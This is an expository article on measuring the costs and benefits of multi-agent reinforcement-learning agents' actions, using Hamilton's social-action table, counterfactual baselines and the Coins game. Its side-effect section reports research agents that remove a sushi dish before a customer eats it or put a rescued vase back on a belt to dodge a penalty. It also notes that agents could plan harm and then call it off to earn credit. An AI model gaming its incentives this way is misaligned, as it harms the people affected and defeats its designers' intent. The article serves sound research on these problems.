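# Measuring the costs and benefits of AI agents' actions to classify them as helping, selfish or spiteful

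## The four kinds of social action and how learning agents are scored

Biologists sort social actions by their effects on the individual that performs them and on others. Researchers can sort the actions of artificial agents in the same way. Many of these agents learn from numerical rewards, so an action's effect on an agent is the reward that agent received after the action minus the reward it would have received if the acting agent had done something else. The first amount is in the record of the run, but researchers have to estimate the second because the alternative never happened.

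### Hamilton's table

This classification goes back to the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, who in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) drew a diagram that crossed gains and losses to an individual with gains and losses to its neighbours. He named only two of the four cells, "altruistic" and "selfish" behaviour, because the effect of natural selection was hard to predict in those two. He marked the others "selected" and "counter-selected", and in 1970 he used the word "spite" for the counter-selected cell. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, proposed "mutual benefit" for the cell where both gain, because biologists were using "cooperation", "helping" and "mutualism" for it in conflicting senses.

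The individual that acts is the actor, and anyone else whom the action affects is a recipient. With an everyday example in each cell, the table looks like this:

| | Recipient gains (+) | Recipient loses (−) |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains (+)** | Mutual benefit: a resident clears snow from a shared drive, and both households can get their cars out | Selfishness: an office worker eats a colleague's lunch from the fridge |
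| **Actor loses (−)** | Altruism: a passer-by gives a stranger an umbrella and walks home wet | Spite: a driver who is ready to leave sits on in a parking space, wasting ten minutes of their own and ten of the driver waiting for it |

Helping, in what follows, means any action in the left-hand column, whether or not it costs the actor anything.

The table classifies actions by their effects, not their motives. The driver in the last cell may be malicious or may not have noticed the other car; the signs are the same either way. Biologists can therefore speak of altruism in creatures without intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the sterile workers of ant and termite colonies as an extreme case, and Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, describes a slime mould in which thousands of cells gather and many of them die to form a stalk that holds up the rest as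 spores. The table also counts incidental help as helping. An elephant's dung feeds a beetle, as West and colleagues point out, and emptying its gut benefits the elephant too, so both signs are positive. They would not call this "cooperation", a term they reserve for behaviour that selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient.

Each sign shows whether a party does better or worse than it would have done without the action. Suppose an action lets an animal leave 10 more offspring and lets its neighbour leave 20 more. The actor has fallen behind its neighbour, and some biologists call this "weak altruism", but the action counts as mutual benefit because both animals leave more offspring than they otherwise would have. This is easy to overlook with game-playing agents, where it is natural to look at who finished ahead.

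Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours an altruistic trait when $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, $c$ is the cost to the actor, and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. Benefit and cost are both counted in offspring. Full siblings have $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so selection favours helping a sibling only when the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Biologists still argue over how to define $b$ and $c$ in Hamilton's rule when effects do not simply add up. Allen (2025) reviews this dispute in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. Engineers have nonetheless applied the rule to machines. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces reproductive success with productivity, the rate at which an agent completes its tasks. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives every agent an artificial genotype,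 a string of bits, and adds to each agent's reward the rewards of the others, weighted by the share of bits that match. Two agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a weight of ¾. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating increases an agent's modified reward exactly when Hamilton's rule is satisfied.

An agent that learns from its own reward alone corresponds to $r = 0$. No action with a positive cost can then satisfy the rule, however large the benefit. Altruism in such an agent would be puzzling for much the same reason that altruism in animals puzzled Darwin.

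### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training changes the policy so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely.

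With two agents, the next state and both rewards can depend on what both agents do. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses the standard description of this, a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. A single move by one player therefore produces two rewards, which can be used to measure the two effects in Hamilton's table, the effect on the actor and the effect on the recipient.

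An agent's return is the sum of its rewards from some moment on, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses $\gamma = 0.96$ for the Coins game described below. At that rate, a reward ten steps away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away counts for about 13% as much.

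Three further quantities come up constantly, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definitions. The value $V(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows its policy from then on. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose an agent is next to a coin, and its policy is to step onto it half the time and wait half the time. If stepping has a Q of 3 and waiting a Q of 2, then V is 2.5, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The advantage therefore already compares an action with an alternative, which is the agent's own average behaviour in that state. In practice nobody knows V and Q exactly except in very small games, so a neural network learns to estimate them from experience.

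When two agents share an environment, each one's V and Q depend on both agents' policies, so an agent's values change when its partner is retrained.

The simplest way to train two agents together is independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its policy using only its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues call such an agent a naive learner. At every update, it moves its policy a small step in the direction that would raise its own expected return if the other agent's policy stayed the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich call the same arrangement selfish training, which can be misleading because "selfish" in Hamilton's table describes what an action does, not the signal an agent learns from. An agent that learns only from its own reward can still clear the shared drive.

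Much of the research on such agents uses social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do worse if none cooperates. Under Lerer and Peysakhovich's stricter definition, some sets of policies maximise the players' total return, but none of these sets is stable, because at least one player could earn more by departing from it. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. Whatever the other player does, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2.

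### The Coins game

Coins spreads the same dilemma over space and time. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced it in 2017, and it has become a standard test. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid (five squares by five in the original) where red and blue coins appear. A player who moves onto a coin's square collects it and gets 1 point, whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

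| What the player does | Player's reward | Other player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collects a coin of its own colour | +1 | 0 |
| Collects a coin of the other player's colour | +1 | −2 |
| Leaves a coin where it is | 0 | 0 |

Compared with leaving the other player's coin, taking it gains the actor 1 point and loses the recipient 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. On these immediate rewards, the action is selfish. Taking a coin of one's own colour gains the actor 1 point and has no effect on the recipient, a case the table has no cell for. West and colleagues would not count it as social behaviour, since they define a social action as one with consequences for both parties.

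The two columns must be kept separate because different kinds of action can change the total by the same amount. Taking the other player's coin changes the total by −1, but so would an action that took 2 points from the actor and gave the recipient 1, which is a wasteful kind of altruism. A total can show that a pair of agents is doing badly, but not which agent helped or harmed the other.

If both players take every coin they can reach, each can expect to finish with about zero points. A player gains 1 point for every coin it takes, but half of those coins are the other player's colour, and each of these makes the other player lose 2 points. Players who take only their own colour avoid these losses, but each is constantly tempted to take the other's coins too. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament results can be used to work out how large that temptation is. Two agents that they had trained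 to cooperate, by rewarding each with the sum of both players' rewards, averaged 68 points each per game. Two selfishly trained agents averaged 2. When one of each kind met, the selfishly trained agent scored about 109 and the cooperative one about −56.

Later versions keep the rewards but change other details. In Foerster and colleagues' version, a new coin appears only after someone has picked up the last one. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), coins appear at random on any empty square, with a probability of 0.005 per step. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library of multi-agent tasks, replaces each coin with another of the same colour. *VS-Bench* (2025) shows the board as a picture to vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. These details affect what a player's move does to the rest of the game.

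### Two differences

Let an actor $i$ take action $a$ in state $s$, let $j$ be a recipient, and let $a'$ be the baseline, the alternative with which someone compares the action. Then

$$\text{own effect} = Q^i(s,a) - Q^i(s,a')$$

$$\text{other effect} = Q^j(s,a) - Q^j(s,a')$$

In both lines, $a$ is the actor's action. $Q^j(s,a)$ is the return the *recipient* can expect after the *actor* takes $a$, which an independently trained agent doesn't normally compute. A negative effect on the actor is a cost, and a positive effect on the recipient is a benefit. The signs of the two effects, with the actor's first, determine the kind of action: +/+ is mutual benefit, −/+ is altruism, +/− is selfishness and −/− is spite.

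The rewards in these formulas must be environment rewards, the points the game gives, which may differ from the training reward. For the cooperative agents in Coins, the training reward was the sum of both players' points. When such an agent leaves the other player's coin instead of taking it, its game score is 1 point lower, but its training reward is 1 point higher because the other player avoids losing 2 points. Calculating the own effect from the training reward would therefore misclassify an altruistic act as mutual benefit. Biologists make the same distinction. Altruism lowers an animal's direct fitness, which counts its own offspring, even when it raises its inclusive fitness, which also counts the effects on relatives.

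Applying the formulas requires three choices. One is which baseline to compare the action with. In the last example, taking the coin rather than leaving it is selfish (+1/−2), but swapping the action and the baseline changes the label to altruistic (−1/+2). The baseline can also be a whole policy. Against a cooperative partner in the tournament, playing the selfishly trained policy instead of the cooperative one had an own effect of about +41 and an other effect of about −124.

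The classification also depends on the period over which effects are counted. The +1 and −2 are effects on a single step's reward, but taking a coin can also affect later rewards. If a new coin appears only after someone collects the last one, taking a coin makes the next one appear sooner for both players. A partner with a memory may also retaliate. Leaving out such later effects can misclassify an action. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) re-examined a model in which animals hold larger territories than they need. Earlier work had called this spite because holding the extra territory reduces the number of offspring the holder produces and harms its neighbours. But the holder's surviving offspring then face less competition, and when Patel and colleagues included that benefit, they found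 that the behaviour was selfish.

The remaining choice is the estimator, the method for estimating what would have happened under a different action. Two of the Coins studies each estimated one of the two effects in the table. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent to detect when its partner was cheating. Whenever the partner departed from the cooperative policy, the agent simulated many copies of the game from that point, half starting with the partner's real move and half with the cooperative one, and took the difference in the partner's average reward. That difference is an own effect, with the partner as the actor. Eccles and colleagues estimated an other effect, which they called "niceness", by training a network to predict how one agent's action changes another agent's return, compared with the first agent's average behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich chose simulation, although it takes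 a lot of computing during play, because the errors of a learned Q accumulate from one step to the next.

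## What an action is compared with

An action's label depends on the baseline, even when everyone agrees about what the action did. Suppose an actor has four options, each with a fixed payoff for itself and for one other agent:

| Action | Actor's payoff | Other's payoff | Compared with Rest | Compared with Forage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 | (baseline) | −5/0: no label |
| Forage | 5 | 0 | +5/0: no label | (baseline) |
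| Help | 2 | 4 | +2/+4: mutual benefit | −3/+4: altruism |
| Smash | 1 | −5 | +1/−5: selfishness | −4/−5: spite |

Help leaves the actor 2 points better off than Rest and 3 points worse off than Forage, so its label depends on which of the two it is compared with. Smash likewise brings a small gain compared with Rest and a loss compared with Forage.

Rest and Forage both leave the other agent with 0, so choosing one over the other affects only the acting agent. With other baselines, the effect on the other agent changes too. Compared with Smash, Forage counts as mutual benefit (+4 for the acting agent, +5 for the other), although foraging does nothing for the other agent. Compared with Help, it counts as selfish (+3 for the acting agent, −4 for the other).

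Researchers have used at least six baselines. In the table below, $k$ is either the actor $i$ or the recipient $j$, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $G^k$ is the return that $k$ received over the episode. $V^k_{\varnothing}(s_0)$ is $k$'s expected return from the starting state if the actor does nothing throughout.

| Baseline | Effect on agent $k$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing from the start | $G^k - V^k_{\varnothing}(s_0)$ | How did $k$ do, compared with an episode in which the actor never made a move? |
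| Doing nothing for one step | $Q^k(s,a) - Q^k(s,\varnothing)$ | What difference did this action make, compared with skipping the turn? |
| Average behaviour | $Q^k(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,Q^k(s,b)$ | Was this better or worse for $k$ than what the actor usually does here? |
| Best selfish action | $Q^k(s,a) - Q^k(s,a^*)$, where $a^*$ maximises $Q^i(s,\cdot)$ | What did $k$ gain or lose because the actor did not simply maximise its own reward? |
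| Current plan | $u^k(x') - u^k(x)$ | What changes for $k$ if the actor drops plan $x$ for plan $x'$? |
| Absence | $G^k - V^k_{\text{absent}}(s_0)$ | How did $k$ do, compared with a world without the actor? |

### Doing nothing

Doing nothing is the obvious baseline. Its problems are well known from research on side effects between 2018 and 2021. A side effect here is damage an agent does on the way to its goal because nobody thought to penalise it in the reward, such as a robot breaking a vase as it takes the shortest route across a room. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. This gives the agent a reason to push the world towards the baseline, so a poor choice of baseline leads to bad behaviour as well as wrong labels.

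Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small grid-world restaurant to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, which they called interference. Whether the agent interferes also depends on how the penalty measures change. According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, two kinds of penalty produced interference with this baseline. A third did not, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so it received the maximum penalty whatever it did.

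Classifying actions by comparing before with after would lead to the same mistake in reverse. The customer is hungry at the start and fed at the end, so an agent that walked past would be classified as helping. The table above therefore omits the starting state.

Comparing with an episode in which the agent did nothing solves this, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But it creates another problem, called offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a vase. The vase is on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty.

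They avoided it with a version of the one-step baseline that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had introduced. The comparison branches off from the previous state instead of the starting state, so the agent is penalized for each change only once. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating both branches further into the future, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing what happens.

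*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where even rollouts are not enough. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the vase breaking is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper recommends going back to the comparison from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

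So the one-step baseline removes the agent's reason to put the vase back on the belt, but also its reason to close the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that undoing an action is desirable if the action was only a means to the task, like opening the door, and undesirable if it was the point of the task, like rescuing the vase. None of the baselines they examined made this distinction, and they called for a new one that would. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggested a compromise in which the agent compares a short stretch of its behaviour with doing nothing over the same stretch. It would then close the door but would not try to reverse things it did long ago. Reversing those could do serious harm if people had since made decisions that relied on them.

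Offsetting is less of a problem for classification than for training, because a label gives the agent no reason to do anything. What remains is a choice between labelling single actions and labelling whole episodes. Suppose the owner of the house loses 10 points if the vase breaks. With rollouts, opening the door has an other effect of −10, since the vase would break if the agent did nothing further, and closing it has an other effect of +10. Compared with doing nothing from the start, the trip as a whole has an other effect of 0. The two actions add up to the trip, and this holds in general. Leaving chance aside, the effect of each action, with the actor doing nothing afterwards, is the term in brackets:

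$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[\, r^k_t + \gamma V^k_{\varnothing}(s_{t+1}) - V^k_{\varnothing}(s_t) \right] = G^k - V^k_{\varnothing}(s_0)$$

Each $V^k_{\varnothing}$ term after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The two baselines therefore give the same total but divide it differently. The one-step labels are more detailed, but they can make an agent look helpful for averting harm it set up itself. A count of helpful actions would include closing the door, even though the trip to the shop as a whole would not count as helpful.

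The one-step formula in the table differs slightly from this, because $Q^k(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that the actor skips one turn and then carries on as usual. Under that formula, opening the door does the vase no harm if the agent always closes the door behind it.

With either version, refraining from harm doesn't count as a benefit. An agent that could have smashed something but rested instead has effects of 0/0, because resting is the baseline. For the same reason, an agent that stands by while someone drowns has done no harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that ordinary language is also unclear about whether inaction is harmful. When Asimov's law forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm "by inaction", it might mean that inaction causes harm, or only that it fails to benefit anyone. The choice of baseline determines which reading applies. If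 the baseline were Help, Rest would have effects of −2/−4 and be classified as spite.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing can also be the most harmful option available. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing will probably cause a crash. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the episode doesn't solve this if the agent took over a car that was already moving. Compared with doing nothing, nearly all driving counts as mutual benefit. An agent that clipped another car's mirror would get the same label as one that drove perfectly, because a crash would have been worse for everyone.

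Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, designed by experts if necessary, though they concede that this takes time and is not always feasible. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had instead argued that the baseline should be whatever happens by default, however bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. That is reasonable for a robot that comes across somebody else's vase on a conveyor belt, but much less so for a driver, who is responsible for steering the car and therefore for the crash that could happen by default.

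In medicine, a practical answer is to compare an action with what a competent person would have done. Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a default action or policy that the analyst picks. The natural default is a placebo when measuring the harm done by a drug, and standard clinical practice when measuring the harm done by a negligent doctor. A doctor who withholds standard treatment therefore does harm by doing nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of well-being, and acknowledges that the verdict will depend heavily on that level. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring the actions of AI agents, allows a contract to specify the default. It defines an action such as sending a payment or deploying code as having a side effect if the action changes the outside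 world compared with doing nothing, or with another inactive option named in the contract, and the agent cannot easily reverse the change.

Richens and colleagues also show that an average effect can hide harm, even when the baseline is not in dispute. In their example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival by 30 percentage points compared with no treatment, so they have the same positive other effect. The first treatment kills nobody, but of every 100 patients given the second, 10 die who would have lived without it. The formulas in the table use expected returns, so they would label both treatments as helping.

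### The actor's habits and its best alternative

The actor's average behaviour is a convenient baseline because the advantage function and Eccles and colleagues' measure of niceness already use it. The drawback is that the same action gets different labels from different actors. Take one agent that smashes half the time and forages half the time, and another that helps half the time and forages half the time:

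| | Average payoffs (actor, other) | Effects of Forage | Label for Forage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual smasher | 3, −2.5 | +2/+2.5 | Mutual benefit |
| Habitual helper | 3.5, 2 | +1.5/−2 | Selfishness |

Rest is altruism for the smasher (−3/+2.5), but the helper gets a worse label for the same action. Refraining from harm therefore counts as helping only for agents that usually do harm.

Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, these effects always average to zero:

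$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q^k(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,Q^k(s,b)\right] = 0$$

An agent that helps at every opportunity has effects of 0/0 every time, and so does one that smashes at every opportunity, because the baseline changes with the agent's policy. The comparison can therefore show when an agent is unusually kind or unkind by its own standards, but not whether it is more helpful than another agent or became more helpful during training.

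The best selfish action, which is Forage in the opening example, is a stricter standard. By definition, no action gives the actor more, so the effect on the actor is never positive and only two of the four labels, altruism and spite, can occur. The resident who clears a shared drive because doing so is best for them has effects of 0/0, and the neighbour's benefit is not counted.

A comparison with the best option also makes it hard to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this point about theoretical work on AI safety, much of which measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result for the people who deployed it. An agent can fall short of that result and still benefit them. Similarly, Help earns the actor 3 points less than Forage but more than doing nothing.

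This baseline is nevertheless the right one for finding out whether an agent gave anything up. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of sacrifice in a grid world based on a Chinese story about a boy who breaks a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. When the vat with the trapped person stood on the shortest route, an agent trained only on these points smashed it and freed the person in about 99% of episodes, because the vat was in the way. When the vat stood off to the side, the same kind of agent never freed anyone. Tong and colleagues then added a bonus for actions that improved the other's situation compared with doing nothing for one step, and a penalty for damage to the surroundings. This agent made the detour and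 freed the person in 99.8% of episodes.

The detour earns the agent slightly fewer points than heading straight for the goal, so it is altruism by that comparison. Compared with standing still for the whole episode, it is mutual benefit, because the agent still collects its point at the end. The rescue on the shortest route is also mutual benefit compared with standing still, so only the comparison with the best selfish route separates the two rescues.

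With this baseline, refraining from harm counts as altruism if the harmful action would have given the actor the highest reward, as taking the other player's coin can in Coins. Refraining from Smash does not count, because Smash gives the actor a lower reward than Forage and a selfish actor would not have chosen it.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will pay to avoid driving over an animal. Whether paying counts as altruistic depends on the baseline. If the baseline is driving on, paying is altruistic, because the model loses the price and the animal lives. If the baseline is the vehicle never setting off, the animal would have lived anyway, so the model loses the price without benefiting the animal.

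### The current plan

Engineers who apply Hamilton's rule to robots need a number for the cost, and the baseline behind that number has shifted as their work has developed. In the opening example of *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot is heading for a target, and its productivity is

$$P_i = (x_i^* - x_i)^\top u_i$$

where $x_i^*$ is the target, $x_i$ the robot's position and $u_i$ its velocity command. This is positive when the command takes the robot closer to its target. The cost is $-P_i$, which is zero for a command to stand still. Doing nothing is thus the implicit baseline. A robot that slows down to let another pass is still making progress, so it has no cost. A robot that backs away does have one, and in a simulation where two robots had to swap places, the less important one did back away to make room.

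Later work compares an action with what the robot is already doing, rather than with standing still. *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025) treats robots as resources that teams can transfer to one another, and moves them only if the system as a whole gains. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to robots with different abilities. The cost is the value that a team's mission loses when a robot leaves, and the benefit is the value that the receiving team's mission gains. Relatedness is replaced by the importance of the receiving team's mission divided by that of the giving team's. Suppose a team would lose 3 units of value by giving up a robot, and a team whose mission is twice as important would gain 2. The robot moves because $2 \times 2 > 3$.

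Multiplying this rule through by the giving team's importance reduces it to the requirement that a transfer increase the two teams' combined weighted total. In five paired fire-fighting trials with 15 physical robots, teams that reallocated robots reached the modelled threshold for stopping the fire every time, and teams with fixed membership reached it twice. This is evidence that reallocating robots helps to put out fires, but the trials did not test this definition of cost against any other.

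Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, use the robot's planned route. If robot $i$ switches from its current route $x_i$ to an alternative $x_i'$ while the others keep theirs, $x_{-i}$, the cost and the benefit to robot $j$ are

$$C_i = u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x_i', x_{-i})$$

$$B_{ij} = u_j(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_j(x_i, x_{-i})$$

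These are the two effects from Hamilton's table, with the sign of the effect on the robot itself reversed. The robot prefers the new route if $C_i < \sum_{j \neq i} \gamma_{ij} B_{ij}$, where the weight $\gamma_{ij}$ (not a discount factor) is the value of robot $j$ divided by the value of robot $i$. In one simulation, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. A low-value robot would accept a cost of up to about 2.7 units to give a high-value robot 1 unit of benefit, while a high-value robot would accept only up to about 0.4 units to do the same for a low-value robot. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same logic to danger, so that a robot may take on extra risk to protect a more critical neighbour.

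Butler and colleagues also describe altruism as leaving the "individually optimal" route, which is a different baseline from the robot's current plan. The two baselines are the same only if the current plan is selfish, and it may not stay selfish because the planner revises routes each round. Suppose a robot plans to Forage and gives the other robot's payoff the same weight as its own. Switching to Help costs it 3 and gives the other robot 4, so it switches. In the next round, Help *is* the current plan, so keeping to it has a cost of zero, although the robot still gets 3 points less than it could by foraging. The formula therefore counts the sacrifice only in the round when the robot switches.

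Comparing an action with the agent's current plan can also make an agent look good for dropping a bad intention. An agent that planned to Smash but switched to Forage has effects of +4/+5, while one that planned to Forage from the start has effects of 0/0. This hardly matters in a team of robots under one designer, but agents with competing interests could earn credit by planning harm and then calling it off.

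Butler and colleagues compared the altruistic planner with a selfish one in which every robot considered only its own utility. They ran 50 trials for each of five combinations of robot values and risk tolerances. The altruistic teams mapped the area about as well as the selfish ones and generally kept farther apart, and in several combinations they exposed the more valuable robots to less risk. But all four robots changed planner together, so each one both gave and received help. The difference in a robot's results therefore does not isolate the effect of its own altruism on itself.

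### Absence

An agent that does nothing can still have effects that an absent agent would not. A robot parked in a doorway, for example, blocks it. Lindner and colleagues note that an early proposal for limiting an AI system's impact compared the world with one in which nobody had ever deployed the agent, and that later work compared it instead with one in which the agent takes no action.

Marklund and colleagues return to the older idea. They give the environment a separate rule for how it changes when there is no agent, $P_\varnothing$, and define the baseline value as

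$$V^{\varnothing} = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^{\varnothing})\right]$$

where $H^{\varnothing}$ is the course of events under that rule and $r^*_\gamma$ is its discounted value to the person who decides whether to deploy the agent. An agent that does better than this is beneficial to that person, and one that does worse is detrimental. The sign says nothing about scale. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the line, so they add a second, usually far lower reference value, for a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, and measure how far towards it the agent has pushed things.

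In the opening example, using the actor's absence as the baseline gives the same labels as using Rest, unless the actor's presence itself affects the other agent. Suppose the other agent would get 1 point if it were alone. Then, compared with absence, Forage is selfish (+5/−1), and an actor that only rests still does harm. Refraining from Smash does not count as helping, since an absent actor would not have smashed anything either. This makes absence a good baseline for deciding whether to deploy an agent or allow it into a shared space.

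Comparing an action with the agent's absence works less well for measuring the effect on the agent itself, because an absent agent has no reward to compare with. Setting that reward to zero is a convention, and it can determine the label. In a game that deducts a point for every step, an agent that plays well and finishes on −20 would count as having made a sacrifice just by taking part. Absence can also be hard to simulate, because a two-player game may not run with one player removed.

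### Using more than one baseline

No single baseline suits every purpose, but using two can separate cases that either one alone would merge. Suppose the opening example had a fifth option, Donate, with payoffs of −1 for the actor and 4 for the other agent. Help and Donate are both altruism compared with Forage, but compared with Rest, Help is mutual benefit and Donate is still altruism. Reporting both labels shows that the helper passed up a larger gain, while the donor ended up with less than if it had done nothing.

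Comparing an action with the best selfish action also helps predict whether an agent will keep helping. An agent that learns from its own reward has a reason to abandon Help once it discovers that Forage gives it more reward, even though Help is better for it than resting. If Forage were not available, Help would be the best selfish action and the agent would have no such reason. Comparing Help only with doing nothing does not distinguish these two situations, because it shows mutual benefit in both.

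Each baseline adds computation because it needs its own estimate of what would have happened, from a value function or a rerun of the episode. Errors in these estimates can flip the sign of a measured effect when the true effect is small. Doing nothing is usually easy to simulate, but finding the best selfish action can mean searching through every option or training a separate selfish agent.

With six baselines to choose from, researchers can probably find one that makes an agent look generous, so they should name their baselines before running a study. In a small game, they can also print the payoffs of every action, as in the table at the start of this section, so that readers can make their own comparisons. This isn't possible for a language model that can reply with any sentence, because there is no complete list of its possible replies.

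## When the effect of an action depends on what others do

In the examples so far, an action had fixed effects once someone had chosen a baseline. Often, though, the effects also depend on what the other agent does. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) gives the example of an animal whose alarm call warns its neighbours but also shows predators where the caller is. The caller therefore benefits less from its neighbours' calls than a silent animal would.

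A small game shows what this does to the labels. Two players each choose whether to help the other. Let $x$ be 1 if a player helps and 0 if not, and let $y$ be the same for the partner. The player's payoff is

$$-x + 3y + 2xy$$

Helping costs the helper 1 point and gives the partner 3. If both help, each also gets a bonus of 2.

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 4 | −1 |
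| **Player does not help** | 3 | 0 |

With not helping as the baseline, the label for helping depends on what the partner does. If the partner does not help, helping lowers the player's payoff from 0 to −1 and raises the partner's from 0 to 3, which is altruism (−1/+3). If the partner does help, helping raises the player's payoff from 3 to 4 and the partner's from −1 to 4, which is mutual benefit (+1/+5).

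### Two ways to measure cost and benefit

The calculation above used what biologists call the counterfactual method. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) defines the cost of cooperating under this method as an individual's reproductive success if it doesn't cooperate minus its success if it does, while everyone else behaves as before. The benefit is the difference its cooperation makes to someone else's success.

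The regression method starts from data on a whole population. It fits each individual's success $w$ with a formula that has one term for the individual's own behaviour and one for its partner's:

$$w = \alpha - cx + by + \text{error}$$

The values of $\alpha$, $c$ and $b$ are those that minimize the squared errors. The cost is then $c$, and the benefit is $b$.

Without the bonus, both methods would give a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, but the bonus can make them disagree. Suppose half the population helps and players meet at random. The formula has no term for the bonus, so the regression spreads the bonus over the other terms and gives a cost of 0 and a benefit of 4. But each player actually gains a point by helping if the partner also helps, and loses a point otherwise.

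The zero is what a player gains on average by helping if it cannot tell what its partner will do. The value function $Q^i(s,a)$ averages over the partner's policy in the same way, so with a partner that helps half the time, the formulas for own and other effect also give 0/+4. To tell the altruistic cases from the mutually beneficial ones, a researcher needs values that depend on both players' actions, $Q^i(s,a^i,a^j)$.

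The regression cost also depends on how many players help. If players meet at random and a share $p$ of them help, the cost is $1 - 2p$. Under the same rules, helping therefore appears to lose a player 0.8 points when 10% help and to gain them 0.8 points when 90% help.

### When helpers meet helpers

The two methods disagree further when similar individuals tend to meet. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Okasha and Martens (2016) compared the regression cost in a general version of this game with the result of a hypothetical experiment. The experimenter picks a non-helper at random and switches it to helping, while everything else, including its partner, stays the same. The change in its payoff matches the regression coefficient if there is no bonus or if pairs form at random. Otherwise, the two match only if individuals tend to meet their opposites and helpers make up one particular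 share of the population.

To see the size of the difference, suppose 100 pairs play the game above. Both players help in 72 pairs, only one helps in 16, and neither helps in 12. That makes 160 helpers and 40 non-helpers. Of the helpers, 90% have a partner who helps, compared with 40% of the non-helpers. This gap of 50 percentage points is a relatedness of ½ in the statistical sense.

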